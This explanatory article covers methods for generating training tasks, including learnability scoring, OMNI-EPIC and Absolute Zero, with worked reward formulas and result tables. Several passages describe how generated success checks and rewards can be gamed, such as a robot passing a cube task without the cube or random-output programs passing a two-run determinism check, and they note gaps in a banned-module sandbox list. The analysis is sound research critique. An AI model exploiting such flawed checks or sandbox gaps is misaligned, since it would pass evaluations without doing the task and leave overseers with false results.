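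The study didn't include PAIRED, which uses a second agent to estimate regret, so it doesn't show that PAIRED's estimate is wrong in the same way. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does argue that PAIRED's second agent can be left without a learning signal and then approximates regret badly.

Regret itself seems to be a sound target. Rutherford and colleagues also tried removing all the unsolvable levels and scoring the rest by failure rate, 1 − p, which then comes close to true regret. This did about as well as the method they proposed. When they kept the unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly because it ranked those levels highest, and a minimax proposer favours them too.

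### Choosing levels by p(1 − p)

Rutherford and colleagues propose replacing regret with the solve rate p, through a score they call learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

The score is 0 for levels that the solver always or never solves, 0.09 for levels it solves 10% or 90% of the time, and peaks at 0.25 for those it solves half the time. The reasoning is that p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product approximates the expected gain. The product is also the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1. In the earlier example of three correct attempts out of eight, p(1 − p) is 0.234, the square of the standard deviation of 0.484 in the GRPO formula.

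Sampling for Learnability has no trained proposer. For the maze task, it generates 25,000 random mazes, runs the solver on them, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training mazes come from this set and half are new random ones. The method rebuilds the set after every 100 updates. The solver's attempts at the candidate mazes take about 2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training, because the simulator runs thousands of mazes in parallel and the solver doesn't learn from these attempts.

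The solver succeeded on 59% of its attempts at the selected levels. To test robustness, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable levels and measured each trained agent on the ones it did worst on. Sampling for Learnability beat PLR, ACCEL and random levels on this test in mazes and in single-robot navigation. The methods had similar average performance over all the levels.

Much of the gain seems to come from dropping levels that the solver always or never solves. A score that treated all the remaining levels alike still beat the regret-based methods in both environments where the researchers tried it, though by less than p(1 − p) did. The exact solve rate at which the score peaks may not matter much, since moving it from 50% to 60% worked slightly better for the robot, but moving it to 99% worked badly.

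Rutherford and colleagues limit the score to deterministic tasks with a yes-or-no outcome. This excludes cases like the hidden coin toss.

### Replies from 2026

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* raises a second objection, this time to p(1 − p). A level that the solver has never solved gets a score of 0 even if it is possible, so the method may ignore the hard levels that the solver needs. The solve rate alone isn't enough to distinguish such a level from an impossible one, though a good enough reference agent could. Other papers have adopted the score anyway, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which uses it to choose levels.

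Mead and colleagues defend regret by proposing a better estimate of it, Maximised Negative Advantage. If the solver predicts a return of 0.8 from some square and then ends with 0, the shortfall counts as regret, because 0.8 seemed achievable. An overoptimistic prediction could make an impossible maze look valuable, so any maze the solver has never solved gets a score of 0. The objection to p(1 − p) therefore applies here too.

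They tested the estimates on hand-designed mazes in which the solver must fetch a key to open a door. Such mazes are rare among random ones. Solvers trained on random mazes succeeded in 52% of attempts, and Sampling for Learnability raised this to 68%. PLR reached 84% with the new estimate but only 29% with MaxMC. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, most random levels are impossible. MaxMC beat the new estimate there, and solvers trained with Sampling for Learnability solved almost no levels.

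Their results for trained proposers are less encouraging. On ordinary mazes, solvers had a 34% success rate when trained by a proposer that built each maze in full before the solver entered it, against 76% when trained on random mazes. Unlike in PAIRED, the proposer's reward came from the new estimate rather than from a second agent. Mead and colleagues attribute the low success rate to a lack of variety in the proposer's mazes and the difficulty of working out which of many placements had earned the reward. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) had already brought PAIRED's performance close to that of the replay methods by encouraging more varied actions and having its agents imitate one another.

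Mead and colleagues instead propose generating the maze while the solver explores it, filling in only the squares that come into view. The proposer can then receive a reward for each part of the maze instead of one for the whole. The method raised the success rate on ordinary mazes to 96%. On key-and-door tests after training on 21 × 21 grids, it reached 80%, while PLR and ACCEL with the same estimate reached 43% and 31%. It takes about four times as long to train as those methods. It also depends on knowing which part of the environment the solver is about to see, which is simple in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or on a real robot.

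## OMNI-EPIC: language models that write new worlds as code

The proposers described so far could only vary features that a person had listed in advance, such as the height of a stump or the position of a wall. OMNI-EPIC uses language models to write each training task as Python code, which can describe almost any simulated world. It builds on an earlier system, OMNI, which dealt with the problem that most of what an agent could learn next is a dull variation on what it already knows. This problem gets worse as the range of possible tasks grows.

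### What learning progress misses

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, started from learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Their training procedure tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages for each task. The first, p_recent, follows the test results closely. The second, p_gradual, is a running average of p_recent, so it lags behind. In simplified form:

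learning progress = | p_recent − p_gradual |

OMNI first reweights both numbers so that changes at low success rates count for more, then samples tasks with high learning progress more often. Without the reweighting, a task scores 0.15 if p_recent has climbed to 0.30 while p_gradual is still at 0.15. A task that the agent always or never solves scores 0. The hidden coin toss also scores close to 0, because practice doesn't change the success rate. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a task that the agent is forgetting also scores highly and comes back into training.

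Learning progress doesn't show whether a task is worth learning. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent that can collect one piece of wood can learn to collect two, then three, and so on up to ten. Its success rate rises on each task in turn, so each gets a high score for learning progress.

OMNI therefore prompts a language model to identify which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next. The prompt describes the environment and lists both the tasks that the agent already does well and the candidates. Zhang and colleagues call this language model a model of interestingness. If it labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the task's sampling weight by 0.001.

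Suppose 91 tasks have the same learning progress, one for making a stone pickaxe and 90 that are variations on collecting things. Sampling by learning progress alone picks the pickaxe task about 1% of the time. Cutting the weight of each variation to a thousandth of its original value raises that to about 92%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 15 Crafter tasks that they considered interesting, 90 boring ones that mostly repeated those tasks with larger numbers, and 1,023 that were designed so that the agent always failed. They trained agents for 100 million time steps, ten times per method, and counted a task as learned if the agent's success rate reached 20%.

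| How the method chose tasks | Tasks learned, of the 105 possible | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent that practised boring tasks less also learned more of them, presumably because making a pickaxe involves gathering wood and stone anyway.

The language model, a version of GPT-3, did almost as well as an oracle that used the researchers' own labels. The test is limited because the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and a task repeated with a bigger number is easy to spot. OMNI also beat learning progress alone when the boring tasks were reworded copies or combinations of interesting ones.

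In a simulated kitchen, the researchers replaced the fixed list with tasks that GPT-4 proposed based on what the agent could and couldn't do. GPT-4 also wrote code that defined which kitchen states counted as completing each task. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when learning progress chose among randomly generated tasks and 0 with random sampling. This comparison favours OMNI, because the researchers tested each agent only on tasks that its own method had sampled, and a random task could require up to ten states in sequence.

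### How OMNI-EPIC makes a task

In the kitchen, GPT-4 chose tasks within an existing world. In *OMNI-EPIC*, language models also write the world, its reward and its success check. The researchers restricted it to a single physics simulator, PyBullet, and an R2D2 robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing.

OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of every task that an agent has learned or has tried and failed to learn. Each entry has an English description and a Python program. A run starts from three seed tasks.

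To propose a new task, OMNI-EPIC picks an archived task at random and retrieves the five learned tasks and five failed tasks most similar to it. It then uses these to prompt Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus for a next task that is interesting and learnable for the robot. The model describes the new task in English.

Claude 3 Opus then turns the description into a program that places the objects, moves them at each time step, calculates the reward, and decides when an attempt ends and whether it succeeded. If the program fails to run, the error message goes back to the model, which gets up to five tries before OMNI-EPIC drops the task.

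GPT-4o then compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and classifies it as interesting or not. A task can be interesting because it is novel, surprising, useful to people or fun to watch. OMNI-EPIC discards uninteresting tasks before any training.

For each remaining task, OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for 2 million time steps, which takes about an hour on two GPUs. The agent starts as a copy of the agent from the most similar learned task, much as a new course in POET starts with a copy of its parent's agent.

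After training, the success check in the program determines whether the agent has learned the task. If it hasn't, a language model revises the environment, for instance by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and training starts again. If the agent still hasn't learned the task after the maximum number of revisions, OMNI-EPIC records the task as failed.

None of these steps measures learning progress. POET applied its minimal criterion before accepting a course, but OMNI-EPIC relies on a language model's prediction of what the robot can learn and tests that prediction only after an hour of training.

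### A bridge with gaps and moving segments

In one run, the archive held both a seed task with gaps in a coloured bridge and a task with a bridge whose segments moved up and down. Claude 3 Opus proposed a task that combined the two.

The program it wrote places two platforms 25 metres apart and joins them with six 3-metre segments, with 1-metre gaps between them. Every segment rises and falls by a metre on a two-second cycle, a third of a second out of step with its neighbour. At each time step the reward is the robot's speed towards the far platform, plus 1 if the robot is above platform level or minus 1 if it is below. The attempt ends if the robot falls too far.

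According to the description, the robot succeeds when it reaches the far platform, but the code requires it to come within 0.25 metres of the platform's centre. That distance is half the platform's thickness. Half its width, 1.5 metres, would match the description. The program for the earlier moving bridge contains the same error. The agent trained on that bridge continued training on the new one and still passed the check.

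### Runs and ablations

Because training takes so long, the researchers did no training in their longest run, which lasted 200 iterations, and assumed that an agent could learn every task. Starting from the seeds, the run produced tasks that included dodgeball, conveyor belts and football with moving goals. To measure variety, the researchers mapped each task to a point on a plane and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than a version without the archive and a version without the judgements of interestingness. The researchers report both differences as statistically significant, but they ran each method only three times. With samples that small, the exact two-sided form of their test can't give a p-value below 0.1, even if every OMNI-EPIC run beats every run of the version it is compared with.

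Some of the variety came from tasks that this robot almost certainly couldn't do. The prompt states that the robot can't grab, carry or stack objects and rules out tasks that need these skills. But published tasks from the long run include stacking dishes in a restaurant and fetching a ball that the robot "needs to lift/carry". Because the run involved no training, nothing could reveal the mistake, and these tasks could inspire others.

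The researchers also did five shorter runs in which they trained agents. In the run they describe in most detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. The failures seem to have guided later proposals. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, later tasks with platforms didn't involve pushing anything across them. After another failed on rough terrain with obstacles, the next task had fewer obstacles.

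| Change to OMNI-EPIC | Result | Unchanged version |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent starts from scratch | 36.8% of tasks learned (median of 5 repeats) | 63.2% |
| The model sees random archived tasks instead of similar ones | 5 tasks learned | 16 |
| The model doesn't see failed tasks | 7 tasks learned | 16 |
| The prompt doesn't ask for learnable tasks | 0 tasks learned | 16 |

The first result is the most solid because both sides use the same 25 tasks and the same training time. The other three compare single runs. The last also changes more than one thing, since only the altered prompt asks for "rich environments with a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which alone would make the tasks harder. Still, the drop from 16 tasks to none suggests that a model needs prompting to propose tasks the robot can learn.

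### Success checks that share the task's mistakes

Fifty people watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its tasks. They agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't separate failures that the check passed from successes that it missed. Passing a failure adds a skill to the archive that no agent has, and later tasks build on it. Missing a success steers the model away from something the robot can do.

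The published code contains examples of both. The bridge check is too strict. In another task, the robot has to push a cube into a target zone, but the check measures the robot's distance from the zone, so the robot can pass by walking there without the cube. In a third, the robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto it and jump on top of the wall, but the check accepts any contact with the wall.

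The researchers argue that a separate success check is less open to exploitation than the reward, because it doesn't affect how the agent learns. But the same model writes both in the same program, so they can share errors. In the cube task, the reward has the same error as the check, because it increases as the robot gets closer to the zone, with a bonus when the robot is inside. In the wall task, the agent can get the reward for "jumping on the wall" by touching it. An agent trained on these rewards could learn the wrong behaviour and then pass the check, though the paper doesn't show that this happened.

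Both language models date from the first half of 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even a model that codes better can misunderstand a task and write a reward and a success check that contain the same error. The researchers also tried having a model judge success from images of the robot, but found the models of the time too inaccurate.

### Interestingness learned from human text

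A language model's sense of what is interesting comes from what people have written. This helps it filter out the tenth variation on collecting wood, but it also limits what the system looks for. The prompt suggests real-world tasks and video games as inspiration, and the published tasks reflect that. OMNI-EPIC reports that an online search didn't find the same worlds, but it can't rule out that they resemble ones in the models' training data. A drill that is tedious to read about may be exactly what a robot needs, but the judge's only evidence about that is the list of what the robot has learned.

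The main measure of progress, POET's ANNECS count limited to tasks that a language model rates as interesting, has a similar weakness. OMNI-EPIC scored the same with and without the limit, and the researchers conclude that all the tasks its agents learned were interesting. But a language model had already screened those tasks for interest, so the two scores were almost certain to match.

Zhang and colleagues expected a more serious problem if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the model of interestingness judged interesting. The generator would find the model's flaws, until the model's judgements were no longer a good guide. They suggest updating the model with fresh human judgements. OMNI-EPIC mostly avoids this problem because only the robot's agents learn during a run, and neither of its language models does.

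### Generated worlds since 2025

OMNI-EPIC trains a specialist agent for each task, and the paper presents no evidence that these agents do well on other tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which shares two authors with OMNI-EPIC, makes the related criticism that methods that generate environments as code tend to discover isolated behaviours without sustaining a progression from one to the next.

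*COvolve* (Sygkounas and Hazra, 2026) goes further than OMNI-EPIC by having language models write the agents as well as the environments, both as Python programs. One model designs environments that expose weaknesses in the current agents, and the other writes agents to cope with them. To keep old skills, the method combines the agents into a weighted mixture that is a Nash equilibrium of the game between agents and environments. In driving, maze and navigation tests, the environments became steadily more complex. Because the game is zero-sum, like the minimax scheme for mazes, the method needs some other safeguard against unsolvable environments.

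Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the best-known recent example, uses worlds without any code to inspect. It is an agent for three-dimensional games, built on the company's Gemini models. As The Decoder reports in *Deepmind's latest AI agent learns by exploring unfamiliar games and AI-built worlds*, Gemini supplies the first examples and feedback, then SIMA 2 generates its own training data and evaluates its own performance. SIMA 2 also completed tasks in worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates worlds from a text or image prompt. It still struggles with tasks that take many steps.

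Genie 3 produces images of a world without a list of the objects in it and their positions. OMNI-EPIC's success check could at least look up where the cube was. In a Genie world, a model has to judge from the images whether the cube reached the zone, which is the method OMNI-EPIC rejected in 2024. Models have since become much better at this, but their mistakes are harder to trace because there is no faulty line of code to find.

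Other work applies the same idea to agents that are themselves language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls for agents and environments to evolve together, with new tasks aimed at an agent's current weaknesses. *GenEnv* (2025) does this by training the task writer. One language model generates tasks and another attempts them. The task writer earns most when the solver's success rate, p-hat, is close to a chosen target. It then retrains on its own tasks, giving each one a weight proportional to

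exp(λ × difficulty reward)

where λ sets how strongly the best-paid tasks dominate. For actions such as calls to a software tool, the solver's reward depends on an exact match with a target answer. For free text, it depends on how similar the two answers are.

Unlike OMNI-EPIC's language models, this task writer is trained on its reward, so any flaw in the reward or the answer key can affect what it learns to propose.

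## Absolute Zero: a model that writes and solves its own code puzzles

Absolute Zero also trains its proposer on a difficulty reward, but it gets the correct answers from a Python interpreter. Zhao and colleagues use the name for the idea of a model that learns only from tasks it sets itself, and call their system the Absolute Zero Reasoner. They applied it to open-weight language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and published the work at the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

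All the tasks are puzzles about short Python programs. Zhao and colleagues chose code because it can express almost any computation, a computer can check it, and earlier work had found that training on code improves reasoning more generally.

### One program, three puzzles

Every task starts from a triplet, which consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of the triplet and has to supply the rest. This program does the same job as one of the paper's examples, in different code:

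```python
def f(numbers):
    table = [2, 3, 1, 0, 4]
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total += table[n]
    return total
```

The program replaces each number using a small table (for example, 0 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 3) and adds the results. For the input [4, 1], the 4 stays 4 and the 1 becomes 3, so the output is 7.

In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input [4, 1] and has to predict the output, 7. It can't run the program, so it has to trace the steps in its reasoning.

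In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and the output 7, and must find an input that produces 7. The inputs [4, 1], [3, 0, 2, 4] and [2, 2, 0, 1] all work.

In an induction task, the solver gets pairs of inputs and outputs, plus a short message, and has to write the program. For the paper's version of this program, the proposer wrote ten inputs, and the solver would see the first five with their outputs:

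| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [0] | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 4 |
| [4, 1] | 7 |
| [2, 1, 0] | 6 |
| [3, 0, 2, 4] | 7 |

The message in this example contains little more than the function's input and output types (a list of integers and one integer) and a request for the rule. A solver that suspects each number has a fixed value can still treat the visible pairs as five equations with five unknowns, and the only solution is the original table. The other five pairs are hidden, so a program that only lists the five visible inputs with their outputs would fail.

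The proposer's job also depends on the type of task. For deduction and abduction, it writes a program and one input, using nearly identical prompts, and the interpreter runs the program, so the proposer doesn't need to know the output. For induction, it gets a program from an earlier task and writes only the inputs and the message. Infinitely many programs fit any five input-output pairs, and the message is meant to narrow them down. The prompt forbids including the program in the message, but the system doesn't check the message.

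Because the output comes from running a program on an input, every such puzzle has at least one answer, provided the program gives the same output each time. Sukhbaatar and colleagues got a similar guarantee by having Alice perform each task before Bob repeated it. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter runs the program, so the proposer can set puzzles that it couldn't solve itself.

### From one seed program to 500 training steps

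The system starts with a single triplet, the identity function that returns its input unchanged. Before any training, the base model writes more triplets, with up to six existing ones in its prompt as examples. Those that pass the interpreter's checks go into a buffer, a stored collection of tasks. Seeding stops when the buffer holds four times the batch size, apparently 256 triplets. The deduction and abduction buffers start as copies of this set. The model then fills the induction buffer to the same size by writing inputs and messages for programs from this set.

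Each of the 500 training steps begins with 64 proposals for each type of task. For deduction and abduction, the system draws six earlier triplets at random from the matching buffer, puts them in the prompt, and instructs the model to write a program that differs from all of them. The prompt describes the result as an "I.Q. test," and the program should require keeping track of changing values over several steps. The prompt lists recursion and dynamic programming as possible techniques, and trees and graphs as possible data structures. The program has to finish within ten seconds.

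The interpreter then checks the proposals. Valid tasks go into the buffer regardless of their reward, so a trivial task can later appear as an example in the proposer's prompt.

Next, the model solves 64 puzzles of each type, starting with the new ones. If fewer than 64 new puzzles of a type are valid, the system adds random ones from the buffer to reach 64. It then scores all 384 responses, half of them proposals and half solutions, and updates the model's single set of weights once.

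Measuring the tasks' difficulty probably takes more computing than practicing on them. The paper's hyperparameter table lists eight attempts per task to estimate its solve rate, but only one response per prompt for training. If all 192 proposals in a step are valid, the model makes 1,536 attempts to measure difficulty and 192 to learn from.

### What the interpreter checks before a task counts

A proposed program has to pass three checks. In one, the interpreter runs the program on the proposed input and rejects it if it raises an error or returns nothing. For induction, it must pass this check on every proposed input.

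The system also rejects programs that use certain Python modules. Zhao and colleagues present this as protection for the machine that runs the code, and the list does ban modules for starting other programs, such as `subprocess`. Other modules seem to be banned for different reasons. `random`, `time` and `datetime` make a program's output change from one run to the next. `hashlib` and `bcrypt` compute hashes, which are designed to be practically impossible to reverse, so an abduction task based on one would be valid but unsolvable in practice.

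A list of banned modules is a weak form of protection. The paper's text gives `shutil`, which can delete whole directories, as an example of a banned module, but the printed list omits it. Python's built-in `open` function can read and overwrite files without importing anything, and only an instruction in the prompt forbids this. The appendix recommends a dedicated execution service for running the code more safely.

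The remaining check is for determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Proving this in general would take unlimited runs, so Zhao and colleagues compare only two runs to save computing time.

Two runs can miss a program whose output is random. A program that ignores its input and returns a random bit would give matching outputs, and so pass, half the time. With three runs it would pass a quarter of the time, and with ten runs one time in 512. The ban on `random` removes the most obvious way to write such a program, but the list of banned modules omits `secrets`, another standard module that produces random numbers.

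If a random-bit program passes validation, the interpreter stores whichever bit came up as the correct output. The hidden coin toss then counts as a valid task and earns the proposer a reward.

Some programs can pass the check every time and still give different outputs in different runs. The paper describes independent runs, but the code shown in it calls the function twice within a single run. By default, Python picks a new ordering for strings in a set each time the interpreter starts, and keeps that ordering until the interpreter exits. A program that returns the first item of the set {"a", "b"} would therefore give the same answer in both calls, but might give the other one in a later run. The paper doesn't report how often proposers wrote programs like this.

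### Why any input that works is correct

The interpreter also checks the solver's answers. For deduction, it compares values rather than text, so the set {1, 2} matches {2, 1}, and 1/2 matches 0.5. The printed code evaluates the solver's answer as Python with the proposed program already loaded, so any implementation has to reject answers that call the program on the given input, because these would always be correct.

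For abduction, the interpreter runs the program on the solver's proposed input and checks whether it produces the given output. It doesn't compare the solver's input with the proposer's, because many inputs can produce the same output.

In one of the paper's examples, the program searches a list for consecutive numbers that add up to a target, and the solver has to find a list and a target for which the program returns 1. The model tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, traced through the program and saw that this failed. After several more tries it reached [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1, which counted as correct even though the proposer had used a different input.

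Another example shows the problem with requiring the two inputs to match. The model proposed an abduction task whose comments describe rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list and transforming each element, for instance by adding 1 if it is prime. The code skips the transformation and uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items produces the printed output. Nobody could work out the proposer's list from that output, so a checker that required it would have made the task unsolvable. With the paper's check, a solver that notices that only the length matters can answer with 20 zeros.

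How sophisticated a program looks does not indicate how hard it is to solve. The proposer earns no reward for a puzzle that the solver gets right every time.

For induction, the interpreter runs the solver's program on all ten inputs, and every output has to match. The solver gets full reward even if its program is written differently from the original or gives different outputs on other inputs.

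### What the proposer earns

The proposer's reward depends on p-hat, the share of the eight attempts that succeeded:

reward = 0 if p-hat is 0 or 1, and 1 − p-hat otherwise

A task that the solver gets right twice in eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it gets right six times earns 0.25. The highest possible reward is 0.875, for a task solved exactly once. Trivial and unsolvable tasks earn zero because, according to Zhao and colleagues, they offer little to learn from.

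The proposer controls only a task's true solve rate p, because the rate measured over the solver's eight attempts, p-hat, varies by chance. It therefore does best by writing tasks whose p gives the highest average reward, which isn't necessarily one in eight.

Suppose the solver makes n independent attempts, each with probability p of success. On average p-hat equals p, so if the reward were always 1 − p-hat, its average would be 1 − p. The rule for tasks that the solver always gets right changes nothing, because 1 − p-hat is already 0 when every attempt succeeds. The rule for tasks that it never gets right does matter, because it replaces a reward of 1 with 0. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so that is the amount to subtract:

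expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n

To find the peak, write q for the failure rate 1 − p, which makes the expected reward q − q^n. Its slope is 1 − n × q^(n − 1), which is zero when

q = n^(−1/(n − 1))

The paper's hyperparameter table gives n = 8, so q is 8^(−1/7), or about 0.743. The best true solve rate is therefore about 26%, and the expected reward at that rate is 0.743 − 0.743^8, or 0.65.

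The peak moves as the number of attempts changes:

| Attempts per task (n) | True solve rate with the highest expected reward | Expected reward at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 26% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 17% | 0.78 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.92 |

With two attempts, the formula becomes (1 − p) − (1 − p)², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is the learnability score that Rutherford and colleagues used to choose mazes. With more attempts, the reward peaks closer to p = 0, because the solver is less likely to fail a very hard task every time. With unlimited attempts, the reward would be close to 1 for a task that the solver gets right once in a thousand attempts, and 0 for one it can never get right.

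A more accurate measurement would therefore make this reward worse. The proposer aims for moderately hard tasks only because eight attempts can't reliably distinguish a very hard task from one the solver can't solve. Anyone who raised n to reduce the noise would also, perhaps unintentionally, reward the proposer for writing much harder tasks. The paper doesn't discuss this, and its claim that the reward is highest for moderately hard tasks is true only when n is small.

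*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes the same point about a similar reward, which rises as the solve rate falls but is negative when the solve rate is exactly zero. The paper plots the expected reward for eight attempts, which turns the drop at zero into a smooth curve and makes different choices of reward look more alike than their formulas suggest. *SPICE* (2025), by contrast, draws Absolute Zero's reward as a straight line that falls as the solve rate rises. This is right for the measured rate but misleading about which tasks the proposer has an incentive to write.

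Even with eight attempts, the reward favours hard tasks over easy ones. A task that the solver gets right 10% of the time earns 0.47 on average, and one it gets right 90% of the time earns 0.10, while p(1 − p) gives both 0.09. A task with a 1% solve rate earns only 0.07, even though it is solvable, because all eight attempts usually fail. Since the interpreter has already filtered out nearly all tasks without an answer, giving no reward when p-hat = 0 mostly screens out tasks that are too hard for the current solver. In the maze experiments, similar rewards had to handle tasks that were impossible to solve.

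The formula can give a high reward to a task that can't teach anything. If the solver guesses evenly on the random-bit program, p is 0.5 and the expected reward is about 0.496, roughly three quarters of the maximum. Even so, *CompassPlay* (2026) describes this difficulty reward, 1 minus the solve rate for tasks solved some but not all of the time, as common.

### Penalties for malformed responses

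Both roles also lose points for responses that don't follow the rules:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solver gives a correct answer | 1 |
| Solver gives a wrong answer in the right format | −0.5 |
| Proposer writes a valid task that the solver sometimes gets right | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| Proposer writes a valid task that the solver always or never gets right | 0 |
| Either role breaks the format | −1 |

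The format requires the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. For the proposer it also covers the interpreter's checks, so a program that crashes, uses a banned module or changes its output between the two runs counts as a format error and earns −1. (The paper doesn't explain what a wrong but well-formatted proposal would be, so the −0.5 presumably applies only to the solver.)

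These penalties make caution worthwhile. An ambitious program that would earn the peak average of 0.65 if it ran, but has a 50% chance of crashing, has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 1, or about −0.18. A safe, trivial program earns 0, so the ambitious program has a higher expected reward only if it is valid at least 61% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty discourages programs that return a random bit. Half of them fail the determinism check and earn −1, and the other half earn about 0.496, for an average of about −0.25. The penalty doesn't discourage a program that returns the first item of a set, because that program passes the check every time.

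A small replication shows how the penalties can dominate early training. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes how a team of three tried to reproduce the method in about five days, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a single narrow family of functions about prime numbers. Whenever a proposal had the wrong format, the solver got a pre-generated problem instead. The proposer's reward stayed negative until around step 180 of 200, when the model learned the format, and then rose only to about 0. For most of the run, the solver was therefore learning mainly from problems the proposer hadn't written. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over the run but dropped when the proposer's format improved. Wingard suspects that learning the proposal format temporarily made the model a worse solver. The run was too short and too small to support many conclusions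 about the original, but it shows that a solver can improve while its proposer contributes almost nothing.

The original has the same weakness. It fills gaps in the solver's batch from the buffer, so the solver's scores alone wouldn't reveal that the proposer had stopped producing valid tasks. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a similar system for web search, penalising the proposer for invalid questions caused this kind of collapse. The larger models in the main Absolute Zero experiments evidently avoided this collapse. It probably helped that their base model could already write short working programs.

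### Six averages for one model

The update that follows has to compare very different rewards. GRPO compares each response with other attempts at the same question, but here each puzzle has only one training attempt. REINFORCE++, the algorithm Zhao and colleagues started from, compares each reward with the average over the whole batch.

They use six averages, one for each combination of task type and role, and call the method Task-Relative REINFORCE++:

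advantage = (reward − mean for this task type and role) / standard deviation for this task type and role

Suppose that in one step the solver gets 48 of 64 deduction puzzles right and 16 of 64 induction puzzles, with no format errors. The mean reward is 0.625 for deduction and −0.125 for induction, and the standard deviation is about 0.65 for both. A correct answer then has an advantage of +0.58 in deduction and +1.73 in induction. If the two types shared an average, every correct answer would get +1 and every wrong one −1. Separate averages give more weight to successes on the type the solver finds harder and to failures on the type it finds easier.

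Separate averages matter even more for the proposer, which can never earn more than 0.875 and often earns 0. If its rewards were averaged with those of solvers, which earn 1 for each correct answer, a good proposal with a reward of 0.5 could fall below the average, and the update would make similar proposals less likely. The same proposal gets a positive advantage when it is compared only with other proposals of the same type.

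One drawback of Task-Relative REINFORCE++ is that it reinforces the solver for trivial puzzles it can already do. In the example above, a correct answer to a trivial deduction puzzle still gets +0.58, because the method compares it with other, harder puzzles. GRPO gives no credit for a puzzle that the solver gets right in every attempt. The proposer gets no reward for trivial puzzles, but the solver still practises them, both in the step when they are new and whenever the system draws them from the buffer again.

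## What the Absolute Zero experiments show about the proposer

Absolute Zero raised the average test score of every model that Zhao and colleagues tried it on. Their controls suggest that most of the gain came from practice at solving tasks, and that training the model to propose better tasks added comparatively little.

### Scores of the 7B models

The main experiments used two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a general model and a Coder model with extra pretraining on code. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores on three coding benchmarks and on six mathematics benchmarks, then took the mean of the two averages. They compared the results with those of models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on human-made problems.

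| Model | Human-made problems in the reinforcement stage | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder model, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder model, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General model, before training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General model, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
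| CodeR1-LC2k | 2,000 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| CodeR1-12k | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The trained Coder model has the highest overall score, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero, because it does fairly well at both mathematics and coding. Three of the models trained on human-made problems beat it at mathematics, and its lead in coding is only 0.3 points. HumanEval+, one of the three coding benchmarks, has 164 problems, so two more correct answers there would have closed the runner-up's gap. Zhao and colleagues give one score per model, with no error bars.

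The 15.2-point rise in mathematics is more striking, because the model had practised only on code puzzles. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with six models trained on human-written coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by an average of 0.65 points. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of the six started from Qwen's Instruct model, which already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The other two started from the Coder model and are a fairer comparison. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far below 15.2.

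But the Instruct model's score of 37.0 also makes the final 39.1 look less remarkable. Some of the rise may come from the Coder model learning to reason its way to an answer at all, which instruction training on ordinary human data also teaches.

### Larger models and a different family

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on Coder models of other sizes and on Meta's Llama 3.1.

| Model | Overall score before and after | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics | Overall gain |
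|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 35.0 to 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 40.2 to 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 40.1 to 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 to 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

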